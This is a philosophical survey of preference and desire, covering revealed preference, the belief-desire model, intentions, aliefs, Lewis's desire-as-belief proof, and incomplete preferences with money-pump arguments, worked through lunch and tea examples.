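Guala objects that revealed preference theorists wanted to remove psychological concepts such as belief from economics. This is a good objection to a strict behaviourist, but Thoma wants only to avoid claims about what motivates people. Beck's objection is more serious for her. He argues that a feature changes someone's choice because their preferences respond to it. An economist who looks for the features that make a difference to Sam's choices is therefore looking for what matters to Sam, even if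 the economist doesn't describe it that way. Thoma could reply that one can discover that a feature makes a difference without knowing what in Sam explains this. But Hausman points out a drawback of her proposal. It implies that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and that nobody could find out what either of them chose just by watching them.

The *argument from causality* is that a pattern of choices cannot cause the choices that make it up. Economists often say that someone chose a thing because she preferred it. If her preference is just her pattern of choices, "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" amounts to "I chose it because I chose it". The pattern might still explain a single choice by showing that it is typical of her, but Thoma accepts that this explanation is thin and doesn't give the cause.

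Some defenders of the pattern view suggest that choices can explain one another, because someone who chose differently in one case would also choose differently in related cases. Beck argues that this mistakes a common cause for a direct one. Suppose Nora takes tea rather than coffee, and would also rather toss a coin for tea than for coffee. If someone jogs her hand so that she picks up the coffee, we have no reason to expect her to toss for coffee afterwards. But a change in how much she likes the two drinks would change both choices. So the choices must have a common cause, which explains the pattern. As far as Beck's argument goes, that cause could be a desire, a rule of thumb or a habit.

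The same choices can have different causes, and the difference can matter in practice. Dietrich and List use Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when the large apple is gone. He may care about how his choice looks in each situation, or he may simply follow a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit these choices, but which one is true could affect the reasons he would give if asked, and perhaps his choices elsewhere.

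Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses only how to vote, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. If economists could cite only her preferences among the votes she could cast, they could explain any vote by saying that she preferred to cast it, which would not help them predict how she will vote when the candidates change.

### Coffee on ordinary days, tea before a meeting

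Thoma's main argument is that mental preferences would explain choices no better than patterns of choice do. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. The flatmate gives a good everyday explanation while mentioning only Thoma's attitudes to a few simple things.

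Suppose that the flatmate now tries to give her a set of preferences that satisfies decision theory. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices imply that she prefers each to the other, unless she is indifferent. But she is not indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted and she had had to look for it. He therefore has to distinguish coffee on a day without a meeting from coffee on a day with one. To cover other mornings, he must add whether she is short of time, whether the milk is running low, and whether there is a tea drinker present whom she wants to impress. Her argument can be put like this:

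1. The preferences in decision theory must be consistent, and people's choices are usually consistent only if the options are described finely.
2. The desires that ordinarily explain actions are for things described coarsely, such as the taste of coffee.
3. People often choose without forming any attitude to finely described options.
4. Even when someone has such an attitude, citing it explains very little unless one also knows the coarser desires behind it.
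5. Therefore, preference in decision theory does not play the role of desire.

In support of the third premise, Thoma describes a woman who makes coffee while half asleep, thinking only of coffee. She would have made tea if she had had a meeting, but she has never compared "coffee on a morning with no meeting, when I am not late" with anything. Some psychological theories also don't require such comparisons. In *decision field theory*, a person attends to one aspect of an option at a time and chooses once her accumulated evaluation reaches a threshold. She doesn't have to form an attitude to all the relevant aspects together.

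For the fourth premise, Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another. If adults ask why and she says "because I preferred it", they will think she is making fun of them, because they want to know whether, for example, the new card was prettier or completed a set. An economist could look for such desires in the pattern of her swaps without assuming that she also has a mental ranking of the cards.

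Beck replies that the role of economic preference doesn't have to be the role of desire, because economic theory can specify the role itself. In the coffee case, that role belongs to the whole mechanism that leads the drinker to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. She need not be aware of all of it, and some parts may do nothing on a quiet morning. Beck concedes that citing such a mechanism explains little about any single choice, but he thinks it helps to explain large sets of choices. Suppose that an economist has seen her only on days without meetings and gives her a utility function that always puts coffee above tea. The function is an accurate summary of what she has done, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, which leads her to tea before meetings.

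This is a good reply to anyone who identifies preferences with the choices a person has actually made. Thoma's definition also covers what someone *would* choose, and the coffee drinker would choose tea before a meeting, so the utility function is false on Thoma's view too. But Hausman has another argument, based on hypothetical choices. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. The prediction that he would choose the toast depends on a disposition he has now, to choose toast if he believed he could have either. He considers this disposition a mental preference.

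Something about the person must make the prediction true, but it need not be a single evaluation. As Guala's pizza example shows, it might be a gut feeling at one time and a habit at another.

Hausman also disputes the contrast between fine preferences and coarse desires. Choices are no finer than desires, because observers see only that Thoma drank coffee one day and tea the next. Even someone who had watched her for many mornings would probably be surprised when she chose tea because of a sore throat. Context independence is therefore an idealisation whether preferences are mental states or patterns. Economists only need to describe the options finely enough for their purpose, perhaps by separating days with meetings from days without. People can easily have attitudes to options described this way. This weakens Thoma's argument in simple cases, but it doesn't show that the half-asleep coffee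 drinker had such an attitude when she made her coffee.

Hausman accepts an important criticism from Guala. If preferences are belief-dependent dispositions, then committees, animals and robots can have them, and their preferences will not have the same causes as a person's. Hausman concludes that his account covers only human preferences. In this respect it is less general than the view that preferences are choices.

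### A product of many considerations

Beck defends the view that preferences are mental states, but concedes the part of Thoma's argument that bears most on desire. If economic theory gives preference its own role, a preference can be a mental state without being the same kind of state as the desire for coffee. Hausman likewise distinguishes a total ranking from the partial considerations that go into it. Thoma allows that people may sometimes form attitudes to finely described options, but holds that these attitudes depend at least partly on attitudes to less finely described ones. If she prefers coffee in her favourite mug to tea in a plain grey one, it is because she likes both the coffee and the mug better and nothing outweighs them.

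All three therefore treat a total ranking as something that other attitudes and processes produce, not as another motive that competes with a person's desires and commitments. So economists' talk of preferences does not support Schulz's view that the mind's basic conative states are comparisons, because a total ranking could come from separate desires, from comparisons, or from a mixture that includes habits and rules.

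Such a ranking can still be very useful. To predict how a higher price will affect coffee sales, an economist needs to know how buyers rank coffee against other things they could buy, and can often ignore why. But the ranking is little help in understanding how the parent decided to go to the school meeting. She wanted to stay at home but thought she ought to go, and a ranking that puts going first doesn't show this conflict. Hausman himself says total rankings are a very poor choice for studying deliberation.

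## The belief-desire model of action

To explain how the parent came to go to the dull meeting, philosophers usually cite her beliefs and desires rather than her ranking of the options. A defender of the two-state model would say that she wanted to do her duty and believed that it was her duty to go. The model combines four claims:

- *Two kinds*: beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state.
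- *Opposite fit*: beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires move people to change the world.
- *Joint need*: every intentional action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it.
- *Nothing else*: intentional action requires no third basic kind of state.

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis gave desire the main role in action. Without desires, nothing would move people to do one thing rather than another. But desire isn't enough by itself. Someone who strongly desires a snack won't go to the pantry for one unless they believe there is food in it.

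The model concerns only the reasons that move people to act. Lecture notes on Michael Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a man standing on someone's foot. He has a reason to get off regardless of what he wants, but his reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that standing there does so. A defender of the model can therefore deny that people ought to do whatever serves their desires.

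The model also leaves open where desires come from. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends the stronger view that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire she already has. According to PhilPapers, some rationalists hold instead that believing one is obliged to give $200 to Oxfam can directly produce a desire to give it. They still think the person needs this desire to act, so they can accept all four claims.

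Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of opposite directions of fit in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in what he bought, while the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote.

Smith replaced talk of mistakes with a claim about causes. Roughly, Nora's belief that there is tea in the tin tends to disappear when she sees that the tin is empty, while her desire that there be tea in it tends to persist and dispose her to fill it. David Sobel and David Copp, among others, have objected that there are exceptions. Some people keep believing something whatever they see, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting his team to win once it is losing. Smith's claim can still hold if it describes only what normally happens, but then it is not a sharp test of whether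 an unusual state is a belief or a desire.

### Intentions

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are neither desires nor combinations of desires and beliefs. Suppose two shops on Nora's way home sell the same tea, and she has no reason to favour either. At noon she decides on the one by the station. She still wants to go to each shop as much as before, but she has now settled the matter. She stops comparing the shops, works out which exit to take, and turns down a lift that would take her another way.

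Intentions also have to meet stricter standards than desires. Nora can reasonably want to spend this evening at the theatre and also want to spend it at home, but she would be making a mistake if she intended to do both. If she intends to go to the theatre, she has to take steps to get a ticket, while someone who merely wants to go does not.

Robert Audi had proposed that to intend something is, roughly, to believe that one will do it and to want it more than any incompatible alternative. Nora's choice between the two shops is a problem for this account because she doesn't want to go to either one more than the other. A defender might say that once she expects to go to the station shop, her dislike of reconsidering makes her want to go there more. But that doesn't explain why she came to expect this, and the obvious explanation is that she had already decided to go there.

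Bratman's case casts doubt on "nothing else" for people who plan, but it threatens the rest of the model much less. An intention has the same direction of fit as a desire, so it still fits within the division between cognitive and conative states, as another kind of conative state. People also do some things intentionally without intending to do them. Bratman imagines a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he tries for each to improve his chances of hitting one. If he hits one, he hits it intentionally. Yet he can't sensibly have intended to hit each, since he knew he couldn't hit both. A desire to hit the target and a belief about how to do it seem to be enough for him to hit it intentionally.

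### Aliefs

Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) begins with visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble and want to get off. Gendler also discusses experiments by Paul Rozin and colleagues, in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they knew it was fudge. She attributes these reactions to *aliefs*, states that link a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, the alief links the sight of the drop to fear and an urge to retreat. A person's surroundings can trigger an alief that conflicts with her beliefs.

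Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino replied that aliefs do not exist, although some related states do. The sight of a drop, fear and an urge are all familiar, and the fact that they often occur together doesn't make them one state. To show that they are one, Gendler would need evidence that when one is lost, the others are too. A guide who works on the walkway every day presumably loses the fear while the drop looks as deep as ever, which suggests that the parts can occur separately.

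The cases are only a limited challenge to the model. Trembling isn't an intentional action, so the model does not have to explain it. Refusing the fudge is intentional, but the model can explain it if the person wants to avoid feeling disgusted and believes that eating the fudge would disgust her. This leaves the disgust itself unexplained. Like habits and cue-triggered wanting, aliefs are evidence that beliefs and desires do not account for everything people do, but they are much weaker evidence that intentional action requires something besides belief and desire.

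There may also be states simpler than either belief or desire. Ruth Millikan used the term "pushmi-pullyu representations" for states that both describe a situation and direct a response to it. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett considers whether beliefs and desires developed from states like these. If aliefs are such states, they are more like a precursor of beliefs and desires than a third kind of state alongside them.

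### Whether a desire could be a belief

Other critics of the model hold that some states, especially moral beliefs, are both beliefs and desires. They call these states "besires" and say that they have both directions of fit. The two directions can concern different things. For example, a besire might be a belief that giving to Oxfam is obligatory and also a desire to give. If someone notices that she hasn't given, that isn't evidence against the obligation, so the state can persist and move her to give. This answers the objection that a besire would have to both disappear and persist when a person sees that the world doesn't match it.

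Smith's better objection is that a person can have the belief without the motivation. A depressed person may be as sure as ever that she ought to give but no longer feel moved to. A defender of besires can answer that rational people, at least, always want what they believe to be good. *Belief and Motivation* (2013) similarly argues that rationality requires a person to be motivated to do what she believes she has most reason to do.

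Lewis tried to prove that even perfectly rational people cannot be like this. He attacked the *desire-as-belief thesis*, on which a rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote his view that this amounts to saying that some states are beliefs and desires at once. Let A be the proposition that the town will build a bridge and G the proposition that it would be good if it did. If D measures strength of desire on a scale from 0 to 1 and P is probability, the thesis is

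D(A) = P(G)

The simplest version of Lewis's proof adds an assumption called *Invariance*, that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. The proof then has three steps:

1. Before someone learns whether the town will build the bridge, she desires it to degree P(G).
2. If she learns that it will, the thesis still applies, so she now desires it to degree P(G given A), the probability that the bridge is good given that the town builds it.
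3. By Invariance, the strength of her desire has not changed, so P(G) = P(G given A).

This equality may hold at first, but ordinary learning can destroy it. Suppose that she starts with four equally likely possibilities and then learns only that at least one of A and G is true:

| | At first | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| A true, G true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, G false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, G true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
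| A false, G false | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(G) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(G given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

She now believes to degree 2/3 that the bridge would be good, so she should want it to that degree. But if she learned that the town was going to build it, she would have to want it only to degree 1/2, which would violate Invariance. The thesis therefore fails for a rational person who has updated her beliefs in the standard way.

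Requiring only that the two strengths be close wouldn't help either, because, as Hájek and Pettit point out, the gap can be large and can go in either direction. If she had learned instead that A is true or G is false, P(G) would have fallen to 1/3 while P(G given A) stayed at 1/2.

### Replies to Lewis's proof

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject Invariance in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. Lewis was working within Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of A usually measures how welcome the news of A would be. Suppose that surviving the day is better than dying by 20 units, on a scale where news that makes no difference scores 0. The scores of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must then add up to 0. If the chance of survival is 0.5, surviving scores 10 and dying −10. If the chance is 0.9, surviving scores only 2 and dying −18, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18.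 Someone who is certain to survive gives survival a score of 0. Socrates similarly says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have.

This reply removes the contradiction but makes the desire-as-belief thesis harder to accept. If the thesis holds on this scale, a person's confidence that survival is good must change as she becomes sure of surviving. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, while the order of better and worse possibilities stays the same. That is a good answer if calling A "good" means comparing it with what one expects. Someone who started out thinking that survival is simply good may feel that the answer uses "good" in a different sense.

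Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a reply that fits the bridge example better. The woman learned that A or G is true, which mixes a fact about the town's plans with a claim about value. If she then finds out that the town will build the bridge, that alone makes "A or G" true, so she loses some of her reason to think that the bridge is good, and it is natural for her to want it less. Invariance is therefore implausible in exactly the cases where the proof needs it. If her beliefs about facts were independent of her beliefs about values, and she learned only facts, the thesis and Invariance could both hold.

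Hájek and Pettit suggest that what "good" means may depend on the state of mind of the person using it. G would then be a different proposition once she learned something, and the proof would fail because it assumes that G stays the same. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. He argued that if we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right probability, but this gives us no reason to think it is the proposition that A is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit respond that several serious theories of ethics do make goodness depend on the person in this way.

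The thesis has another problem that doesn't depend on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. Our desire to save both is about twice as strong as our desire to save either one. If we are 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, the thesis implies that we are about 190 per cent sure that saving both would be. The strength of a desire can't be just the probability that its object is good, because things can also be good to different degrees.

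Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already avoided this problem by proposing that a rational person desires something as strongly as she *expects* it to be good. If she thinks the bridge is equally likely to do 10 or 4 units of good, she desires it to degree 7. Broome held that the thesis is consistent with decision theory and that both supporters and opponents of the two-state model should accept it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think Broome's thesis can be consistent if the content of claims about value can vary.

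Lewis's proof rules out a simple version of the idea that desires are beliefs, but not every version. Even if another version succeeded, it would not refute the two-state model. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, a defender of that model can agree that rationality requires desires to match beliefs about value, since two different states can match. The case of the depressed person is more directly relevant to whether there is one state or two, because she seems to have kept the belief and lost the desire.

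### Desires as predictions

Some neuroscientists propose a different way to explain action with one kind of state. On *predictive-processing* accounts, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual input. It can do this by changing the prediction, as in perception, or by changing the world, as in action. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an outstretched arm. The prediction is false at first, and the arm moves until the prediction is true. On this account, the outcomes we want are outcomes that the brain in some sense expects.

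In the mathematics, the logarithm of an outcome's probability replaces its utility. Suppose that Nora's utilities are 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for no drink. Raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers and divide by the total, and the result is a set of probabilities:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Logarithm of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| Coffee | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
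| No drink | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The logarithms are one unit apart, like the utilities, so the probabilities contain the same information about what Nora wants. But we could convert any utilities over a finite set of outcomes this way, so the conversion is no more evidence that desires are predictions than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit is evidence about heat.

Andy Clark argues in *Beyond Desires?* (2020) that a mind made of predictions can still have desires. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press accept in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that the predictive theory of the mind might unify a great deal, but argue that it leaves important features of thought and behaviour unexplained.

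The difficulty appears when Nora hears that the shop is probably shut. She now gives herself a 5 per cent chance of getting tea, but she wants it as much as before, so the figure of 0.665 must not change. Her brain therefore has to keep two sets of probabilities, one that it revises when the evidence changes and another that it uses to choose actions. Standard models of this sort store preferred outcomes separately from estimates of the state of the world. Both sets may consist of predictions, but one functions as belief and the other as desire. Pober accepted much the same when he said that an expectation can be a desire if its owner uses it as one. So these accounts may reduce the mind's basic materials to one, but that material still has two distinct roles.

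### Why desires might have evolved

If desire has a role distinct from belief, this raises the question of why animals would have evolved states to fill it. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, examines Kim Sterelny's argument that most animals did not evolve such states. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny starts with simple systems in which one cue triggers one response, such as the one that makes a cockroach run from a gust of air. These systems fail when cues are unreliable, often because other animals benefit from deception. To tell their own eggs from a cuckoo's, for example, reed warblers use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal that combines many cues, and can use the result to guide many actions, has something like a belief.

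Sterelny thinks that there was no similar pressure to develop desires, by which he means representations of goals that an animal can use in planning. An animal's organs all benefit from its survival, so evolution would not favour organs that sent it misleading signals. Thirst is a fairly reliable sign that it needs water, and if it is both thirsty and frightened, a fixed order of priority can determine which drive it acts on. He asks what an animal would gain by having preferences about drinks when it could just feel thirsty. He allows that humans, and perhaps a few other species, have desires of this kind, but thinks that much human behaviour does not depend on them.

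Spurrett replies that signals inside the body can be hard to interpret even when they are honest. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that evolved to detect sugar. The body has no single temperature sensor, and the ratio of cold to warm receptors is about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks. Even an animal with perfect information about its needs would still have to decide what to do. A thirsty animal might go to a waterhole where predators gather, or eat something juicy nearby. These options differ in water, food, effort and danger. An animal governed by a fixed order of drives can't give up a little of one good to get a lot of another.

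In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett argues that an animal can solve this problem with internal states that represent the expected value of each available action. Natural selection will favour those states if their benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run them. He cites experiments in which monkeys chose between rewards by moving their eyes. Before a monkey moved, activity in the neurons that control each movement varied with the reward it could expect from that movement.

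Spurrett calls these states "preferences", but he distinguishes them from desires. They belong to systems in the brain rather than to the animal as a whole. They need not be conscious, represent a goal or be anyone's reason for acting, and some insects probably have them. He also says that once the terms are clear, he and Sterelny may not disagree much. His argument therefore supports the two-state model only indirectly. It explains why animals would rank their options, but not why they would have states that combine with beliefs the way Nora's desire for tea does.

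In later work on the order of evolution, Spurrett discusses computer programs that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, using only reward prediction errors and no model of what leads to what. He takes this as evidence that valuing could have evolved before anything like belief, though he warns that programmers often give such programs a neat description of the situation that an animal would have to work out for itself. If he is right, "joint need" holds at most for intentional action, because a creature could behave sensibly by valuing its options without acting on a desire and a belief.

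### What heterogeneity leaves of the model

Heterogeneity is a serious threat to the two-state model if we read the model as a list of the mind's working parts. If planning, craving and pursuing a goal depend on different mechanisms that respond to different things, then "desire" doesn't name one part. We could add intentions to the list and divide desires into several kinds, but the model would then have more than two states.

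Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett used beliefs and desires to interpret whole agents. Dennett's method is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He describes a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the program's code stated that aim, but the description was useful because it identified a real pattern in how the program played. Similarly, someone who says that Nora wants tea may be right whether she goes to the shop because of a plan or a craving.

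Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, also denies that beliefs and desires are things inside a person. He repeats Anthony Kenny's point that it is a mistake to ask how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had. On his view, having a belief is similarly a condition of the whole person, more like owning a book than having a lung. If so, no discovery about the brain could show that "belief" covers two parts, because the word never referred to a part. But Hunter's account of desire, which takes the same approach, has serious problems. He holds that to want something is to lack it and need it in order to be good in some way. A smoker who craves a cigarette doesn't seem to need it to be good in any way, and people often lack things they need without wanting them.

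Interpreting an action requires some attention to its causes. Davidson himself pointed out in 1963 that someone may have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Suppose Nora wants tea and also wants to see a friend who works in the tea shop. Either desire would make her trip reasonable, but she may have gone only because she wanted to see her friend. Davidson concluded that a person's reason for acting must be among the causes of the action. His conclusion doesn't require all such causes to work by the same mechanism, so differences between mechanisms are not a direct objection to it.

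The method is less useful when the mechanisms conflict. A rat that has become averse to sugar, but has not tasted it since, keeps pressing a lever to get it. An interpreter who knows that sugar would now disgust the rat, and that the rat knows the lever delivers sugar, would expect it to stop. She can say afterwards that the rat still wanted sugar, but to predict what it will do next she has to know about incentive learning.

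The model can also be read as describing roles. A belief is then whatever carries information that an agent can use for many purposes, and a desire is whatever sets a goal that the agent pursues using that information. Several mechanisms can fill each role, so the model can hold even though wanting depends on more than one. But it applies only where the two states combine in this way, and some of what people call wanting doesn't involve that combination. The model can explain why a visitor drove to the Grand Canyon and paid to go out on the glass walkway, but not her urge, halfway across, to get off it.

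## When several processes amount to one utility function

A single utility function can represent a person's preferences even if several mechanisms lie behind what she wants. Her preferences need only be complete and transitive, and very different processes can produce such preferences if they combine in the right way. But processes that each rank the options completely and transitively can also combine into preferences that no utility function represents.

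Suppose Nora can have a sandwich, a curry or soup for lunch, and three processes influence her choice. She usually buys a sandwich, sometimes a curry and hardly ever soup, so her habits favour them in that order. Her appetite is strongest for the curry and weakest for another sandwich. When she plans ahead, she ranks the soup first because it is cheap and healthy, and the curry last because it makes her sleepy.

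| Process | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | sandwich | curry | soup |
| Appetite | curry | soup | sandwich |
| Planning | soup | sandwich | curry |

### Votes, weights and priorities

Nora might choose between any two lunches by majority, taking the one that at least two of her three processes rank higher. Habit and planning rank the sandwich above the curry, habit and appetite rank the curry above the soup, and appetite and planning rank the soup above the sandwich. No utility function represents her choices, because they form a cycle even though none of the three rankings does.

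She might instead give each lunch 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, and weight the processes. With weights of 0.5 for habit, 0.3 for appetite and 0.2 for planning, the sandwich scores

0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2

The curry scores 2.1 and the soup 1.7. These totals are a utility function, and they come from the same rankings that produced a cycle. If hunger changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the sandwich scores 1.6, the curry 2.4 and the soup 2.0, so the sandwich drops from first to last. With equal weights, every lunch scores 2 and Nora is indifferent.

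One function can cover both her hungry and her ordinary choices if we count "curry when hungry" and "curry when not hungry" as different options. But she could still lose money by paying to swap a curry for a sandwich at eleven and paying to swap back at one. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, describes a similar problem for people who value rewards in inverse proportion to their delay. By that rule, £10 tomorrow is worth 10 and £15 the day after is worth 7.5, so a person takes the £10. Ten days earlier, the values were about 0.9 and 1.25, and the same person would have chosen the £15. Economists tend to call this inconsistent, while behavioural psychologists see someone who always follows the same formula.

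Adding up scores also requires more information than the three rankings contain. If the curry's appetite score were 4 instead of 3, the appetite ranking would stay the same, but the curry's total would rise to 2.4 and overtake the sandwich's. The scores therefore have to measure something comparable across the processes. A priority rule doesn't require comparing the strength of a habit with the strength of an appetite. If planning always takes priority, Nora ranks soup above sandwich above curry, and that ranking is complete and transitive.

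### Preferences with gaps

Suppose now that Nora swaps one lunch for another only if all three processes rank the new one higher. Their rankings disagree about every pair, so she keeps whatever she has. If we add a fourth option, a sandwich with a free coffee, which each process ranks just above the plain sandwich, she will swap the plain sandwich for it but make no other swap. Her preferences are transitive but incomplete.

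Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Nora has a preferential gap between the sandwich and the curry, because the free coffee doesn't make her willing to give up a curry for a sandwich. So even if preferences are only patterns in choices, they may be incomplete, because a small improvement may not change a person's choices as it would if she were indifferent.

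Economists have long doubted completeness. In 1962, Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) quotes this remark and models an agent who has an optimistic and a pessimistic assessment of each act, and who ranks one act above another only if it is better on both.

No single utility function can fully represent preferences with gaps, but a set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved this for lotteries in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, given the other standard axioms and a technical condition on the prizes. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. A single function can be consistent with the preferences the agent does have, as *Coordinate-free utility theory*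 (2025) notes, citing a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn. If we give the sandwich with coffee 4, the plain sandwich 3, the curry 2 and the soup 1, the numbers are consistent with all of Nora's preferences, but they also imply several she doesn't have, such as one for the curry over the soup.

The functions in the set need not correspond to parts of the agent. Nora's three processes supply three functions that represent her preferences, but two would be enough. One could rank the lunches as habit does, and the other could put soup first, then curry, then the sandwich with coffee, then the plain sandwich. These two rankings agree only that the coffee improves the sandwich, so they yield the same preferences as the original three, yet the second matches neither her appetite nor her planning. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that such representations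 exist under surprisingly weak conditions if the set can be infinite, and infinitely many functions could hardly each correspond to a working part of a mind.

If one process is enough to justify a choice, the gaps disappear, but preferences can become intransitive. Suppose Nora counts one lunch as at least as good as another whenever at least one process ranks it that way. She can then compare every pair. Habit ranks the plain sandwich at least as high as the curry, and appetite ranks the curry at least as high as the sandwich with coffee. Transitivity would require the plain sandwich to be at least as good as the one with coffee, but no process ranks it that high. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies both kinds of rule for choices where the probabilities are unknown, and shows that joining two processes with "or" can make preferences complete.

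Real people's preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports incompleteness and intransitivity together in data on choice under uncertainty. Economists have models that allow one or the other, and theorists have shown that allowing both is coherent. But according to the paper, nobody had put a model that allows both into the form of the standard theories or tested one on data.

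### Whether gaps are costly

John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, argued in *Why Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences need not waste anything. His main example was financial markets, where each trader may maximise a utility function but the market as a whole does not, because what it will accept depends on its history. He concluded that if a system has incomplete preferences and nobody can exploit it, it can be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. Nora's rule of unanimity fits this description.

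Thornley disputed a related claim, common in AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems people usually cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, doesn't mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the underlying claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

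Gaps are still open to a money pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose Nora has a sandwich with coffee, no longer insists on unanimity, and will accept any swap unless she strictly prefers what she has. Someone offers her a curry for the sandwich and coffee, then a plain sandwich for the curry. If she accepts both offers, she has lost the coffee and gained nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) regards such arguments as compelling evidence that rationality requires completeness.

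Thornley answers that Nora's preferences never force her to make both swaps. She can follow a policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. If she gives up the sandwich with coffee for the curry, she keeps the curry. As long as her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which offers are coming and can reason backward from them, this policy never requires her to choose something she likes less. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in her preferences.

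Wentworth has since changed his mind about vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that a veto protects an agent from sure losses but also makes her miss gains. Their example is two friends who must agree on pizza toppings, but the argument also works for Nora's lunches. Suppose she starts with a plain sandwich on 50 days and a curry on another 50. On 20 of the sandwich days, someone offers her a curry. On 40 of the curry days, someone offers her a sandwich with coffee. If she insists on unanimity, she refuses every offer.

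She could instead commit in advance to accepting every curry, and toss a coin once to decide whether to accept every sandwich with coffee or none. She can then expect 20 swaps of each sort. On average, she still has curry on 50 days, but she has a plain sandwich on 30 instead of 50, and a sandwich with coffee on the other 20. This is an improvement by the standards of each process. Whichever way the coin falls, her new rule for accepting swaps fits a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to complete them.

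They list several limits to the argument. The parts of the agent must expect the same offers, and bargaining between them must not break down. The agent also has to be short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it makes the commitment. This combination is odd for a person, although they suggest it might make sense if a designer or evolution had shaped the agent's preferences beforehand. It is hard to see what the commitment would be in Nora's case, because a habit can't sign a contract the way two friends can. Some further process would have to adopt the policy and enforce it against the others.

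An agent who looks ahead at the moment of choice does not need the commitment. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes that the agent compare whole plans and follow any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beats. Suppose Nora has a plain sandwich and knows she can swap it for a curry, and then the curry for a sandwich with coffee. Keeping the plain sandwich is worse than swapping twice, so she rules it out. She may stop at the curry or go on to the coffee, since she prefers neither to the other. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, including in a broad class of cases with uncertainty.

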